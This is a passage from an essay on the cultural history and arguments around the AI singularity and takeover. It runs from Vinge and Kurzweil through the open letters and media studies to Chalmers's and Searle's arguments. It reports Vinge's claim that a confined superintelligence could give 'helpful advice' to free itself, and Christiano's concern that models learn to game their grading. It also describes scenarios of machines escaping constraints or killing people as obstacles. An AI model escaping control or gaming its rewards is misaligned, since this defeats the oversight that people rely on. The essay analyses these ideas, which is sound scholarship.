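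### From a NASA symposium to the bestseller list

Vinge thought that science-fiction writers like himself were the first to feel the singularity's effects. When they tried to extrapolate carefully from existing technology, they ran into "an opaque wall across the future". His 1993 paper reached readers outside NASA that winter, when the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version. Vinge predicted that the idea would loom larger over human affairs until it became commonplace.

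Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our "tool" than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He imagined its startled designers protesting that "all our previous models were catatonic". He thought that if computer hardware or our ability to program it fell short, nothing would ever "wake up" and the runaway would never begin.

He also argued that nobody could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over the years, he wrote, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. This is a good argument that the machine could get out, but it assumes that the machine would want to. Readers can easily miss that assumption because they are imagining themselves as the prisoner.

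Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to *Wired* magazine's readers in April 2000 with his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He traced his worry to a hotel bar in 1998, where he heard Kurzweil arguing with the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil expected people to merge with robots, and Searle replied that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Until then Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction.

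Joy feared that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which goes off only once. They could do this without being sentient, so if he was right about the danger, Searle's objection did not reduce it. Joy wanted scientists to give up some lines of research altogether.

Kurzweil reached the largest audience. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) outlines how the idea spread. A Singularity Institute opened in California in 2000. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. In 2006 Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, started an annual Singularity Summit, and in 2012 Google made Kurzweil a director of engineering.

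Kurzweil's books presented the awakening as good news. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that machines would claim to be conscious and that people would believe them. He also expected people to connect their brains to computer networks by the 2030s, so nobody needed to be left behind. Goode describes a television documentary in which the physicist Michio Kaku told an audience to stop fearing an uprising and prepare for a merger with machines, after which we would be "like the Gods". Kaku looked forward to the new minds that the *Terminator* films presented as a threat, but both took it for granted that machines would develop minds.

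### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

In 2014 the warnings began to come from famous people. A University of Nottingham blog recounts that the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and a fourth colleague wrote an article for *The Independent* on 1 May. The Hollywood film *Transcendence*, in which a dying scientist uploads his mind to a computer, prompted the article. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was tempting but might be "our worst mistake in history".

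Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. That autumn Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called AI "our biggest existential threat" and warned that humanity risked "summoning a demon" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. By the end of the year all this had "the media buzzing", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014).

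Musk, Hawking and Bostrom were describing different machines. Musk's demon has a will and means us harm. Hawking's machine would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, as in Good's loop, whether or not it had feelings. Bostrom feared a machine that pursued whatever goal people had given it and was as indifferent to us as we are to ants on a footpath. In his best-known example, someone tells a superintelligence to collect as many paperclips as possible, and it destroys the world by turning it into a paperclip factory, without needing to become conscious or change its goal.

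Someone who knew the debate only from headlines could easily have missed these differences. Musk's phrase was short and frightening and fitted the films, while Bostrom's example sounds silly until someone explains it. As a remedy, Musk hoped people could merge with machines through a "neural lace", a device that Goode traces to the science-fiction novels of Iain M. Banks, who had not meant it seriously.

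In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) objected to the people giving the warnings, calling them "expanding experts" whose expertise in their own fields is undeniable but whose knowledge of AI is questionable. Between 2014 and 2018, their statements spread from the press into government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, while experts on AI were mostly absent from the debate.

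This describes Hawking and Musk fairly well, but others less well. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and in January 2015 many AI researchers joined Hawking and Musk in signing an open letter that called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. The letter, which said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", was much calmer than the interviews, and perhaps for that reason newspapers were less interested in it.

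It is also unclear whether more specialists would have made the debate more sober. Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019, for the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*. They said that hype could harm their research, because people might expect or fear more than the field could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to get funding.

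Some specialists thought the famous commentators were worried about the wrong danger. Galanos quotes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who counted six black people among an estimated 8,500 attendees at a leading AI conference in 2016. She wrote afterwards that she wasn't worried about "machines taking over the world" but about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community".

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

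Newspaper coverage gives a rough measure of how much of this reached ordinary readers. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published since January 1986 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate it from pessimistic to optimistic, and mark which hopes and fears from a list it contained.

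Articles about AI became rarer after 1987, reached a low in 1995 and multiplied from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level. The fear that AI would take jobs also rose sharply, while the complaint that AI was making too little progress faded after peaking in 1988.

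The tripling started from a small base. The readers marked loss of control only 231 times in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph even if only one of its three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out were wrongly included. Requiring two readers to agree would have removed these mistakes but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases. So the upward trend is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

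A more important problem is that Fast and Horvitz described loss of control to their readers with the examples of Skynet and *Ex Machina*, so we can't tell from their figures whether the newspaper was writing about machines that become conscious or machines that carry out a badly chosen goal. One of their examples, from 2009, concerns a group of computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead people to lose control over systems used for everything from waging war to chatting with customers. Nobody in that passage expects the systems to become conscious. Horvitz had convened the group as president of the main American association of AI researchers, and the newspaper put its story about the meeting on the front page shortly before coverage began to climb.

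The two researchers also looked at the subject headings the newspaper gave its articles about AI. The link between AI and the heading "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s. Between 2010 and 2015, the headings most typical of AI included "driverless vehicles", "empathy" and "doomsday". Fear of losing control grew while the newspaper filed less of its AI coverage under science fiction, which suggests that the subject was moving from the culture pages into the news.

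Fast and Horvitz then trained software on the marked paragraphs and ran it on public posts from Reddit, a discussion website. Fear of losing control of AI became more common there too between 2010 and 2015. This doesn't show that the newspaper changed anyone's mind, since people on Reddit had seen the same films and heard the same warnings.

### Why the story grips people

Goode thinks the story holds people's attention in the cinema and in the news for much the same reasons. It centres on a tipping point after which we no longer control our own technology. It inspires both awe and dread, as powerful new technologies often have. The machine in the story is also uncanny, because it seems both alive and not alive.

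His best evidence for the last point comes from videos by the robotics company Boston Dynamics, in which employees push and kick robots to test their balance. The robots have exposed working parts and only loosely resemble people or animals. Many viewers still found the videos upsetting, though they probably didn't believe the robots could suffer. If so, people can react to a machine as if it had a mind while being fairly sure it doesn't, and a film or headline may produce the same reaction.

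Sophia, a talking robot with a human face, had a similar effect. She appeared on an American talk show and addressed the United Nations, and Saudi Arabia announced that it had made her a citizen, which Goode regards as clever marketing. Many viewers called her expressions "creepy".

Unlike many critics of the hype, Goode would keep such stories. AI is technical and the future is abstract, so he doubts that most people would join the debate without something to catch their imagination. He objects that the singularity story deals with the fate of humans in general, and seldom with which humans will benefit or who will own the machines. The enthusiasts and the doomsayers also agree that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, which gives the public little reason to think it has a say.

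Goode reaches these conclusions by interpreting films, videos and online comments, and he doesn't measure what audiences took from them. His explanation seems plausible, but fame may account for much of the attention in 2014, since newspapers would probably have given wide coverage to a warning from Hawking about almost anything.

### The open letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people began talking to a machine that answered in fluent sentences. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on existential risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The signatories asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and elsewhere in the letter called the systems "digital minds".

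The 2015 letter used the word "systems". The later letter's "minds" that "replace us" sound much more like characters in a story, although the letter doesn't say that these minds would feel anything or hate anyone.

A second statement followed in May. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco asked people to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The one-sentence statement mentioned neither minds nor superintelligence, which probably made it easier to sign. People could sign it whether they feared a conscious machine or terrorists using AI to design a virus.

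The first signatories of this statement were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for the neural networks behind modern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, so Galanos's complaint about absent experts hardly applies here. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament.

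Specialists were now prominent on both sides. The Living Library reproduces some of the replies. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, who had shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, called the doom-mongering "preposterously ridiculous". Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, thought it "an absurd use of our time". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, saw no more evidence of such a threat than in 1950. She added that "ghost stories are contagious", which is close to Goode's explanation, though Goode is more sympathetic to such stories.

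Scholars also often describe dangerous machines as conscious. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, found in two large academic databases in September 2024. A considerable proportion of the papers linked the loss of control to mental states such as consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. One author defined intelligent machines as "sentient machines". Another expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality", and a third used the moment when machines become self-conscious to separate the near future from the distant future.

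This is hard to reconcile with Eden's report that nearly all scholars reject the idea of a robot uprising. Part of the explanation may be that an author can expect conscious machines without expecting them to hate us. The choice of papers also matters, because Bareis and colleagues left out books and blogs, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky set out their arguments about indifferent machines. Still, the awakening story appears in some peer-reviewed papers as well as in films.

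### Method, mind and morality

The most detailed study of the debate in these years is by Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles published between January 2018 and June 2024, and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They then used software to find groups of words that appear in similar contexts. They also interviewed 30 people who work in AI in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Thirteen people took part both times.

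On Twitter, the words closest to the topic the researchers labelled "existential risk" were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". People evidently discussed the best and worst outcomes in much the same terms. The word "sentience" appeared instead in a topic about technology leaders, next to the names of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. This is only one word in one topic, but it fits Galanos's view that a few famous people strongly influenced how the public talked about AI.

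Anthis and colleagues identify three main debates in the texts and interviews. The first, about method, is whether people build AI from the top down by writing rules or let its abilities emerge from large amounts of data. The second, about mind, is whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a coworker. The third, about morality, is mostly whether to slow AI development or speed it up.

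People still use Hartree's argument of 1946. Paul, who had sat on an AI ethics committee, told the interviewers that nobody can call an AI evil for "just doing as it was told". Sergio considered talk of AI coworkers a marketing ploy and said that "to me, it's still a tool". Raymond called a chatbot "an early proto-entity". Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI laboratory, instead described the systems as a "cacophony" of ten million personalities, probably without any overarching goal, and thought it a mistake to imagine yourself in their position.

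Raymond also reversed the usual fear by worrying about machines that have no will, because a mere tool can't refuse an order from someone evil. He wanted a machine smart enough to say no, whereas in the films a machine that refuses orders is usually the first sign of trouble.

Researchers who study how people work with machines treat the user's independence and the machine's independence as separate questions. Anthis and colleagues found that the public debate tends to reduce them to a single scale, with the tool at one end and the humanlike coworker at the other. A system that acts with great independence but feels nothing has no obvious place on that scale. Neither does Bostrom's paperclip machine, which may be one reason it is so hard to explain.

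The study is better evidence of which arguments people use than of how common those arguments are. Anthis and colleagues found their interviewees through LinkedIn events, one researcher coded all the interviews, and the paper doesn't give the share of people who held each view. It also relies on English-language newspapers, and the findings may differ elsewhere. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared how often the press in different countries reports various kinds of AI risk and found significant differences for every kind except privacy and security.

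Anthis and colleagues also suggest that a warning can backfire when people simplify it. If someone says that superintelligence is coming and that we therefore need strict regulation, investors may remember only the first half. Their example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that Yudkowsky played a critical role in the decision to start the company. Yudkowsky had spent years urging people not to build such systems before they knew how to make them safe.

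### From the gentle singularity to the Hinton Lectures

Altman and Yudkowsky both addressed the general public in 2025. In June Altman published an essay, "The Gentle Singularity". "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, adding that it had so far been much less weird than one might expect. He described what the AI industry was building as "a brain for the world", the kind of comparison Hartree had objected to. The brain in the essay is cheap and helpful but has no will of its own, and people decide what to do with it.

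*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, came out in September. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them, and so can't choose what the systems will want. By "wanting" they mean that a machine steers towards a result and finds ways around obstacles, as a chess program steers towards a win. The argument doesn't depend on the machine feeling anything, but readers could easily miss this because "wanting" implies consciousness in everyday speech.

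"AI 2027", a scenario published online that April by a group of forecasters, is told as a story, with dates and named AI systems. In El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's summary, AI becomes smarter than most humans, possibly as early as 2027, though the forecasters did not claim that everything in the scenario would happen that year. The story has two endings. In one, the machines kill almost everyone because people are an obstacle to their plans. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane call this attitude "cognitive indifference", which differs from Skynet's fight for survival.

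In October the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. They welcomed "innovative AI tools" but distinguished them from superintelligence, which would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They defined superintelligence entirely by what it could do, much as Good had, and did not mention consciousness.

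Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people had expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

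In the same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

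## Is the singularity story a religion, a sales pitch or a warning?

If Whittaker was right that the warnings of 2023 were ghost stories, that leaves the question of why so many people believe them. Some scholars think the singularity is a religious hope retold with computers. Others think talking about it brings companies money and influence. Its defenders reply that it is a claim about machines, and that people should judge it by the arguments for it rather than by who believes it.

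### Salvation by computer

The best-known jibe about the singularity comes from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). According to the SF Encyclopedia, a character in the book calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", after some Christians' belief that God will lift the faithful up to heaven. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has developed a serious version of this comparison.

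In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: believers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found the same features in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. They complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and they expect us to escape these limits by copying our minds into machines. They suggest that even the dead might return as simulations. In their books, evolution and accelerating technology replace God as the guarantee of a happy ending.

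Kurzweil makes little effort to hide the singularity story's resemblance to religion. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, notes that Kurzweil called his own work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion.

Geraci also compares the West with Japan, where people grew up with different religious ideas. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories installed their first robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and in 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton built for the new emperor's celebrations. Geraci thinks such traditions help explain why the Japanese welcome robots into public life. They may, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways.

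The religious parallel fits Moravec and Kurzweil much better than Good or Bostrom, who don't promise anyone salvation. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, Geraci himself explains that God promised a new world in the ancient texts, and that such texts encouraged people in times of persecution. A forecast that machines will kill everyone offers no such encouragement. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds the old promise among today's technologists too, but she also describes a dream of mending the world and escaping the body. Religion seems to explain the hopes about the singularity better than the fears.

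### Do sceptics keep the myth alive?

Geraci noticed that *Rolling Stone*'s 2009 profile of Kurzweil gave him another chance to win people over, even though the writer disagreed with him and quoted several opponents. In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore (2020) turn this kind of observation into a general theory. They call the thinking machine a "technological myth", meaning a story about technology that a society keeps retelling, whether or not it is true.

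They wanted to know how writers presented AI to educated readers between 1950 and 1975. They chose *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* because both had enough articles on computers, cybernetics and intelligence, and leading AI researchers wrote in them for people outside their field. They took 1,240 articles from *Scientific American*'s index and found about 600 more by going through every issue of *New Scientist* from its launch in 1956. They then closely read about 100 highly relevant articles from each magazine.

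They found that writers borrowed words from other subjects, especially words for human minds. A 1971 article headed "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" was about a robot with a sense of touch. Writers also treated what AI was failing to do as something it would soon achieve. One article in 1960 suggested that AI might help to cure cancer, since cancer could be defined as an error in a feedback system.

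Critics and enthusiasts argued throughout, even in the optimistic years. In 1951, the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it.

Martin blamed the press for the image of the thinking machine, but Natale and Ballatore show that AI researchers spread it too. Both accounts could be right, because the engineers who calmed reporters in 1946 did not yet have a field of artificial intelligence to promote.

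Their boldest claim is that sceptics help keep the myth alive. They compare AI with parapsychology, the study of supposed paranormal phenomena, where believers and debunkers give each other reasons to continue. A question that nobody can settle keeps attracting attention, and every rebuttal repeats it to a new audience. Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, see the same pattern in the dispute over LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers believed had become sentient. Google denied it, and the dispute revived the myth.

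This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They would need to show that interest in AI rose after its critics spoke up, or that similar technologies faded because nobody criticised them. Scepticism can also reduce funding. In the 1970s, amid widespread doubts about AI, its main funders cut their spending. Such cuts may close a laboratory even if the myth survives.

Ballatore and Natale's method also cannot separate empty promises from sound ones. In 1973 *New Scientist* admitted that a computer able to beat an international chess master was still a long way off. The chess optimists turned out to be right, though it took until the 1990s. Ballatore and Natale describe themselves as agnostic about whether human-level AI is possible, yet they also write that hopes of reaching it are "still likely to be disappointed", a forecast that their study of magazines does not support.

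### Who gains from the warnings?

In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that the story is mainly about power and profit. He points out that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are building it. They talk about a future catastrophe and so present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", who need enormous investment and little outside control. Meanwhile, the public hears less about warehouse workers whose every movement is dictated by an algorithm, or about the badly paid moderators who look at images of abuse so that AI can learn to filter them out.

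O'Sullivan's best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them. Within days Altman was back and the board members who had opposed him were out. O'Sullivan concludes that the company set aside its talk of saving humanity once that talk put the money at risk. This is decent evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but it gives us no reason to think AI is safe. If superintelligence really is dangerous, it is rather alarming that the board couldn't remove the man in charge of building it.

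*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the benefits of extinction talk more precisely. It makes a company's product sound powerful, which is good publicity and attracts investors, and makes the work sound important, which attracts staff. It can persuade governments to write burdensome rules that large companies can afford and their smaller rivals can't. It also lets a company call for regulation while lawmakers leave copyright and surveillance alone. Newspapers benefit too, because stories about doom sell. Well-meaning academics can promote these interests without knowing it.

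Critics disagree about what the companies want from governments. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes alarm as a justification for rules that entrench the dominant companies. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls existential risks "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow urgent ones, and says they reinforce calls for unregulated progress. If both strict rules and no rules count as evidence that alarm serves the companies, it is hard to see what could refute that claim. Bristow and colleagues avoid most of this problem, because a company could consistently want strict rules for hypothetical machines and lax ones for the products it already sells.

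AI executives know that people suspect their motives. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explained that he had avoided discussing AI's benefits partly because companies that do so "can come off like propagandists", and then discussed them at length. It is fair to point this out, but executives have little room to avoid suspicion, since critics can call both their hopes and their warnings advertising.

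Commercial interest also doesn't explain who gives the warnings. Turing and Good had no AI to sell. LeCun and Gomez worked for companies that stood to gain from AI hype, yet they ridiculed the statement on extinction. The distraction claim, that warnings make people care less about present harms, is about audiences, and researchers have tested it by experiment.

### When a company slows down

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei also called for laws that would require outside testing, place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept pace with their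 abilities. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from making its models more capable to projects such as alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend.

A company that warns of danger purely as a sales pitch for its own power has good reason to keep warning people and no reason to stop training. The delay therefore seems to count against the simplest version of O'Sullivan's argument. A year earlier, he had called Anthropic's emphasis on safety "elaborate safety theatre".

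A cynic could reply that delaying a model by six weeks may be worthwhile for the headlines it brings around the world. Anthropic had already raised $81 billion before its stock market debut eleven days earlier, and its existing products stayed on sale. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Amodei also repeated that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

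Other parts of the announcement seem more likely to hurt Anthropic's business. Amodei said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which presumably means losing sales. Few companies would want outsiders to have "employee-like access" to their secrets. A law that blocked the most capable models would affect the leading companies first, although it might also stop anyone from overtaking them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed the calls for guardrails. The two rivals may share a worry, or they may both want rules that protect their lead in the market.

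So the delay is only weak evidence of sincerity. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic held back a finished and profitable model for a long time while its competitors sold theirs, or backed a law that cost it more than it cost them. People can believe a warning and also profit from it.

Some corporate warnings are even less informative, because companies that sell shares must tell investors what might go wrong, and their lawyers would rather list too many dangers than too few. Anthropic warned of existential risks to humanity in a filing, and newspapers put the warning in their headlines.

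### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers thought academics had neglected the singularity, perhaps because it sounded so speculative. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out Good's reasoning as a formal argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, a machine at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

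1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. He also qualified each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or not wanting to.

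Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain seems to be a biological machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. The second argument is weaker, as he later accepted, because intelligent life may have needed extraordinary luck. However rare that luck is, any observers will find themselves on a planet that had it.

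The second premise depends on whether people can easily improve the method that produces AI. Some methods are hard to extend. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at reproducing doesn't lead to more intelligent babies. Simulating a brain more accurately would also only give you the same brain. Companies now make AI with machine learning, which looks much more extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

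The third premise is the most doubtful. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each machine can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if the gain halves each time, to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it started.

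Chalmers finds the first pattern more plausible, partly because small differences between people can matter so much. For example, Turing helped to invent the computer, and the average person did not. But this example compares people working on a new problem, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

The argument rests on few other assumptions. Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, so the machines need not be conscious. They don't need general intelligence either, because a narrower ability could sustain the cycle of self-improvement. If good programmers can build better programmers, programming ability could explode, along with any other abilities that depend on it. How many abilities depend on it is an open question.

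Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue. Anthropic's six-week delay is a very small example of such a choice. When Chalmers raised this possibility at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the US government wouldn't block such research, because a foreign power might then get there first. Amodei gives much the same reason for not stopping: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

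### Have the critics answered it?

Eden complains that critics often attack the plots of films instead of the hypothesis, and that some even attribute those plots to authors who have rejected them. He also objects to name-calling, such as an American think-tank calling Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". He has a point, but believers are partly to blame for the focus on films, since they have often used them to explain what they mean.

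Academic critics have generally done better. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries on his paper. He counted about seven outright sceptics, only three of whom discussed his premises in detail. The others mostly objected that machines would lack understanding, a body or a culture. These objections don't rely on film plots, but Chalmers could fairly answer that engineers might give machines these things.

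The computer scientist Drew McDermott did attack the third premise. He pointed out that if each improvement is exponentially smaller than the last, the series reaches a limit, as in the 21 per cent example. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the objection only by definition, since McDermott can still ask why anyone should expect the next such generation to exist.

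In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) criticises the same weakness, arguing that the hypothesis relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has done enough to defend them. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who wrote about one of Chalmers's talks for the IEET, a technology think-tank, complained that Chalmers wouldn't define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published paper does define them, though loosely.

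*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that people should become more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future, because sixty years after Good's paper machines had shown neither recursive self-improvement nor strategic misalignment. But Chalmers's loop begins only when machines become good enough at designing machines, so both sides would have predicted decades without an explosion. Some sign of self-improvement has also since appeared. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is not yet a loop that runs without people, and the estimate doesn't show whether the gains will shrink.

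### Why origins don't settle truth

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. Kurzweil may want to live forever, and Altman may want investment, but neither motive makes the third premise true or false.

Neither Geraci nor Natale and Ballatore claim to have disproved the singularity story. Geraci writes that its promises matter "whether or not they are plausible". Natale and Ballatore follow the principle of symmetry from the sociology of science, which says researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. A study that follows this principle can't debunk a belief, because it would have reached the same result if the belief were true. Bristow and colleagues add that a field with objectionable origins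 can develop in valuable directions.

Motives matter when we have to take somebody's word for something. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain model is dangerous, and its maker then says it is. If the company would have said so anyway, your estimate should stay at 10 per cent. If it is three times as likely to say so when the model really is dangerous, your estimate should rise to 25 per cent. A suspicious motive can therefore make a warning worthless, but it doesn't turn the warning into evidence of safety. Reassurance from a company with a product to sell should be judged the same way. Motives don't matter for Chalmers's argument, because anyone can check it without trusting him.

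The origins of a belief help explain how it spreads. A story that resembles familiar religious ones is easy to remember and pass on, and journalists have a reason to keep returning to a permanent controversy. Companies and wealthy donors can pay for the versions they like. This is partly why the idea of the singularity has lasted past so many of its predicted dates.

The spread of a belief can affect whether it comes true. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologists' example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and all withdraw their money. He suggests that the expectation of a technological singularity could itself disrupt society, whether or not the machines ever arrive. O'Sullivan argues that if enough people believe superintelligence is coming, investors will fund it and researchers will join the companies trying to build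 it, leaving other kinds of AI short of money and researchers. He means this as a criticism of the prophecy, but it is also a reason to think the prophecy might come true. Fear of superintelligence could make it less likely, by persuading people to stop building it.

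## Would a machine need consciousness or creativity to be dangerous?

Chalmers's argument doesn't require conscious machines, but it leaves open whether the machines would harm us. People who think that machines only calculate have given opposite answers. The technology writer Nicholas Carr gave both in one 2015 essay on his blog, Rough Type. He first said that most of us should find it reassuring that machines "think like machines", because they will keep following their programmers' instructions and won't turn us into their servants or pets. He then warned that mindless machines carry enormous risks, because they can't question their own actions.

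His example was Knight Capital, then Wall Street's biggest trading firm. On 1 August 2012 it switched on a new share-trading program with a bug that flooded the exchanges with irrational orders. In the 45 minutes staff took to diagnose and fix the problem, the program made more than four million deals, with $7 billion in mistaken trades, and nearly bankrupted the company.

Carr doesn't contradict himself, since he was reassuring people about rebellions and warning them about accidents. Bostrom worried instead about a machine that does exactly what its instructions say and is extremely good at it.

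### Searle's case for staying calm

John Searle, who told Kurzweil that robots couldn't be conscious, argued for much of his career that computers understand nothing. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), published after his death that September, revisits his best-known thought experiment, the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. People outside think somebody in the room understands the language, but the man is only matching symbols.

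In October 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for *The New York Review of Books*. His argument that it won't rise up and kill us has roughly five steps:

1. Computers are not conscious, and running a program does not make them conscious.
2. Nothing can have real beliefs, desires or motives unless it is conscious.
3. So computers have no real motives.
4. A computer would need a real motive to set out on its own to destroy us.
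5. So superintelligent computers will not set out on their own to destroy us.

Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, argues that our best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than our best tables and chairs, because they don't want anything either. He says the main objection to this premise is that consciousness may arise from sufficiently complex information processing. He doubts this because a mouse can feel fear and his laptop can't. But a mouse's brain has tens of millions of neurons working at once, so it isn't obvious that the laptop's processing is more complex.

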